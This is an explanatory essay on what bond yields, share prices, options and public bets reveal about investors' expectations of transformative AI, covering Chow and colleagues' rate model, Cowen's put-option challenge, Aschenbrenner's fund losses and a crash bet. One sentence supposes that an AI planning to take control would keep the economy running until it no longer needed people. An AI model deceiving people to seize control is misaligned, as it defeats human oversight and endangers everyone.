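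Chow and colleagues also built a model for people who are unsure when AI will arrive and whether it will kill them. They started with Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which imply a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction when it came. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The chance of extinction hardly matters, since raising it from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The date matters much more:

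| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

### Rates and growth in practice

Past data give the theory some support. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Chow and colleagues found that high real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledged that this evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

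Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates rose when professional forecasters raised their long-term growth forecasts. Rates also rose after bursts of valuable patents, which should make people expect faster growth. Inflation-linked bonds are fairly new, so the paper also estimated real rates for 89 countries by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from the interest on ordinary bonds, with similar results. Growth forecasts for these countries were nowhere near 30%, though, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

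There is less evidence on extinction, since nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues relied mainly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they can't show how bond prices would react to a danger that most investors have never taken seriously.

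Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021, and the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues found no real rate above 5% anywhere in their data, so they thought investors considered transformative AI within ten years very unlikely.

Smaller probabilities of transformative AI are much harder to detect. The American 30-year rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, from −0.4%, and Chow and colleagues attribute this to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response, not to AI. In their model, going from no chance of transformative AI to a 20% chance by 2043 would raise the rate by only about one percentage point. An observer watching the rate could easily miss a substantial change in investors' timelines, or infer one that hadn't happened.

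The rate has risen since, and was around 2.5% for most of 2025. That is still below the 2.8% that the model gives with no prospect of transformative AI, though the model already overstated the rate in 2022. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that by July 2026 investors in AI companies were worried about higher borrowing costs. But rates were still far below the roughly 16% that the model gives if transformative AI is 50% likely within five years.

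A moderate rise in interest rates has many other possible causes. Governments with large debts may have to offer more interest to find buyers for their bonds, and companies that borrow to build data centres compete for the same savings. The companies are borrowing because of AI, but this can raise rates even if no lender expects explosive growth, because the companies only need to believe that the data centres will be profitable.

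### Could AI lower rates instead?

The Ramsey rule in its simple form assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that drops this assumption. In its model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. People who fear that AI will take their jobs and make others rich have good reason to save and to choose safe assets.

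Chow and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this worry. They argued that rich investors matter most in setting interest rates, and that these investors will want to save less if they expect to become much richer. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Their reply works best if the people who will own the AI already know they will, because otherwise even the rich have a reason to buy safe bonds.

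Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on the value of money depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but entirely new goods might make it more valuable. For example, people who expect AI to invent a treatment for ageing soon may want as much money as possible when it goes on sale.

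### Is anyone paid to correct the rate?

The most popular objection under the original post was that traders had not thought about when transformative AI will arrive, so bond prices couldn't contain an estimate. One user answered that plenty of people at Jane Street, a large trading firm, read LessWrong. But another pointed out that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off. An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and find someone willing to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

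A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* explained why interest rates might stay wrong for longer than share prices. A trader who spots an underpriced company can buy its shares and profit when others notice. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can spend their own savings, but nobody pays an analyst to work out whether a client should spend more now because the risk is 10% rather than 1%. Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement, as the theory predicts, but his decision has no visible effect on a $17 trillion market.

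Commenters also argued about whether investors reacted too slowly to COVID-19. American shares began to fall sharply on 20 February 2020, about two weeks after some forum members started stocking up on food. One commenter thought investors had been slow. Another had thought so too, but changed their mind after finding that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. A delay of a few weeks would not explain why investors ignored a danger, such as AI, that people had discussed publicly for years.

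The low interest rates of 2022 are decent evidence that the owners of most of the world's wealth were not planning for transformative AI within ten years, but weaker evidence that they were right. The superforecasters in the XPT thought about AI for months that year and still expected far too little progress. There is no strong reason to think that bond investors, most of whom had thought about AI much less, predicted it better.

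### Trades that pay in time

People who think that investors are wrong can bet against them in several ways, but some of these bets might pay too late to be useful:

| Trade | When it pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow for decades at a fixed rate and spend the money | Immediately | AI is late and the borrower must repay |
| Sell long-term bonds short | Before AI arrives, if rates rise first | Rates fall, or a catastrophe comes before investors change their minds |
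| Buy shares in AI companies | Before AI arrives, if profits or expectations rise | Shares crash first |
| Buy options that gain from a crash | Before AI arrives, if shares crash first | Shares keep rising until the end |

Investors who hold AI shares only for the dividends that AGI would bring have to wait until after AGI arrives to be paid. So do traders who hold a contract on AGI's arrival date until it settles.

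Borrowing doesn't require anyone else to change their mind, and it can also cost a pessimist less than a bet on doom. Chow and colleagues suggested borrowing to fund AI safety work and called this "impatient philanthropy".

To sell a bond short, an investor borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and long-term bonds fall the most. By the rule of thumb that Chow and colleagues used, a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a bond fund with an average term of about 20 years by 60%. The rule overstates the loss when rates rise this much. A 20-year bond that pays nothing until it matures would lose about 44% if its real rate rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

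Paul Christiano had written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. This trade suits his view of AI better than Yudkowsky's. If the economy speeds up over several years, interest rates have time to rise and the investor has time to spend the profit. If AI suddenly kills everyone in a fairly normal year, rates may never rise. The trade can also make money for reasons unrelated to AI, as in 2022, when inflation pushed up rates and anyone who held it all year would have made a large profit.

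Shares are a more obvious investment, but it isn't clear that fast growth would raise their prices overall. Suppose a company pays a dividend D next year, and its dividends then grow forever at the same rate as the economy. Its shares are worth D/(r − g). Replacing r with ρ + σg gives

price = D / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, the shares are worth 100 times the dividend at any growth rate, because the higher interest rate cancels out the higher dividends. If σ is 2, they are worth 33 times the dividend at 2% growth and only about three times at 30%. An AI company's shares can avoid this fall in value if its profits grow much faster than the economy. High prices for AI companies are therefore evidence that investors expect those companies to win a lot of business, but not that investors expect 30% economic growth or are unworried about extinction.

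### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has long argued that people who expect AI to cause a disaster should bet against the stock market. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he proposed that they do this by keeping their shares but spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money" put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a price well below the current one. These options are cheap and usually expire worthless, but they pay a lot if the market crashes.

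Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation was that AI would greatly boost the economy, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm before everyone dies, during which the options would pay well. He suspected that people who refused to buy them did not really believe things would get so bad.

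Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* describes two other common answers. One is that the worriers have already got rich by buying shares in the chip company Nvidia, and the other is that nobody can bet on something so unpredictable. Cowen thinks short positions reveal more about what people really believe than shareholdings do, since shares tend to earn a normal return even if their owner is completely wrong about AI.

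*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) defended investors who worry about AI but buy shares that would gain from it. People worried about AI safety had mostly given Yglesias optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this has some chance of ending in extinction. An investor who agrees with both claims should mostly act on the first, so for investment purposes the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing that people worried about AI would buy the same things as people enthusiastic about it.

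The argument between Cowen and his critics depends mostly on whether shares would crash before AI killed everyone. Suppose a put option costs $1 and pays $20 if the market crashes within a year, so it breaks even at a 5% chance of a crash. Suppose also that ordinary crashes of that size happen in 3% of years. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within ten years is assuming a chance of about 2.2% a year. If a crash always came first, the total chance of a crash would be 5.2% a year, and the options would barely be worth buying. If a crash came first only half the time, the total would be 4.1%, and each dollar spent on options would return 82 cents on average.

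Someone who put the chance of doom within ten years at 85% would do much better, getting back more than $2 for every dollar even if a crash came first only half the time. Cowen's challenge is therefore reasonable for people who are nearly certain of doom soon and expect visible trouble beforehand. It is much weaker against Chivers or anyone else who expects AI companies to be making record profits when doom comes.

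According to a commenter on Chow and colleagues' post, the trade has a precedent in early 2020, when some people who saw the pandemic coming bought put options and made large profits. But a pandemic closes shops and factories long before most of the deaths occur. An AI that was planning to take control would have good reason to keep the economy running until it no longer needed people, so a similar bet might not pay off before then.

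Even if people worried about AI did buy put options, an outsider would learn little about their beliefs, because many investors buy them to protect themselves against an ordinary crash. Someone with most of their savings in Nvidia has an especially good reason to do so.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

The largest known bet by someone who expected AGI soon was on rising share prices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whom Chow and colleagues thanked for his help with their post, published an essay called "Situational Awareness" in 2024, arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started a hedge fund of the same name. Within about two years it was managing well over $20 billion, according to Zuckerman and colleagues. It invested in companies including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the cloud-computing company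 Nebius. It also borrowed from banks to make its bets larger.

All four companies' shares fell steeply in July 2026, as investors worried about how much AI companies were spending. The fund's lenders demanded more cash to protect their loans (a margin call), and Ken Griffin's investment firm, Citadel, bought the shares that the fund had paid for with borrowed money.

BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner told investors his fund had lost 65% after fees between July and September, but was still up 88.5% since January. The fund must therefore have gained about 439% in the first half of the year (1.885/0.35 = 5.39). Someone who invested at the start of July would need a gain of 186% to recover their loss.

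Borrowing can ruin an investor who is right about AI. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares, and its lenders require its own money to make up at least a quarter of the portfolio's value. A fall of about 11% in the shares would break that limit. The fund would then have to add cash or sell shares, and it would gain nothing if the shares it sold later recovered. Shares in the portfolio of the actual fund involved in the sale to Citadel rose on the day news of the sale came out.

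Borrowing can lose money in the long run even if there is never a margin call. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that fortunes come from choosing the right size, timing and leverage for a trade, not from being right. If an investment earns m a year more than the cost of borrowing on average, with a standard deviation of v, a fund that holds L dollars of it for each dollar of its own grows faster than the interest rate by roughly

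L·m − L²·v²/2

Suppose shares return an average of 20% a year more than the interest rate, with annual volatility of 50%. Over the long run, a fund that holds them without borrowing would typically beat the interest rate by 7.5% a year, while one that borrows a dollar for each of its own would fall behind it by 10% a year. The borrowing fund has the higher average return because of a few lucky outcomes, but most investors in such a fund would eventually lose most of their money.

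The fund's results are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because memory chips and fuel cells sell well as long as companies keep building data centres, whether AGI is coming in 2027 or 2040. The July crash also did not show that Aschenbrenner's timeline was wrong. Investors had changed their minds about what AI companies were worth, but AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected during the months in which he lost the money.

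Aschenbrenner very likely believed that spending on AI would keep growing, because he bet his career on it as well as his investors' money. Cowen's complaint that shareholders can't lose much by being wrong doesn't apply to someone who borrows heavily to buy a few volatile companies. But most of the money was probably other people's, and hedge fund managers usually keep a share of the gains without refunding any losses, so they have a reason to take large risks even if they are not especially confident. His portfolio is not enough to work out how much probability he gave to AGI arriving by any particular year.

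*Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet by Aschenbrenner only a week after the sale to Citadel. He told investors that the fund would now be more careful, summing up its approach as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." In the same month, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was considering trading with borrowed money again.

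### A bet on a crash

In May 2025 Remmelt and Marcus Abramovitch bet $5,000 against $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. In the comments, Vasco Grilo offered bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines, which led to his bet with David Manheim on unemployment.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* says that Remmelt would win if at least two of these things happened:

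- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the end of 2026.

Remmelt put the chance of this at about a quarter and Abramovitch at about 4%. Those estimates gave Remmelt an expected profit of $2,500 and Abramovitch one of $3,800. Eleven days later Remmelt had lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. He had also called the bet a hedge, because he planned to spend any winnings on organising people against AI companies weakened by a crash. If a dollar were worth 40% more to him after a crash, he would break even at one in eight.

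The criteria did not match Remmelt's forecast very well. He expected investors to stop funding AI companies that were losing billions of dollars a year, but thought customers might well keep paying for subscriptions. He had wanted to use investment figures or Anthropic's valuation. Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or a single unusual deal could distort these, so the two settled on revenue. As one commenter pointed out, Remmelt could then win only if sales fell by about half, which he did not think was the most likely kind of crash.

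In early 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI's revenue had been $13.1 billion in 2025, and both it and Anthropic had already earned enough in the first two months of 2026 to pass the bet's thresholds for that year. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked for payment.

Both men expected AI to develop more gradually than people with the shortest timelines did, so the result is not evidence of which of them has the better AGI forecast. Abramovitch offered to make a similar bet again because he saw no reason to expect a crash. A few months later, investors' doubts about AI spending nearly destroyed Aschenbrenner's fund. That was much closer to the kind of crash Remmelt had in mind, but it would not have won him the bet.
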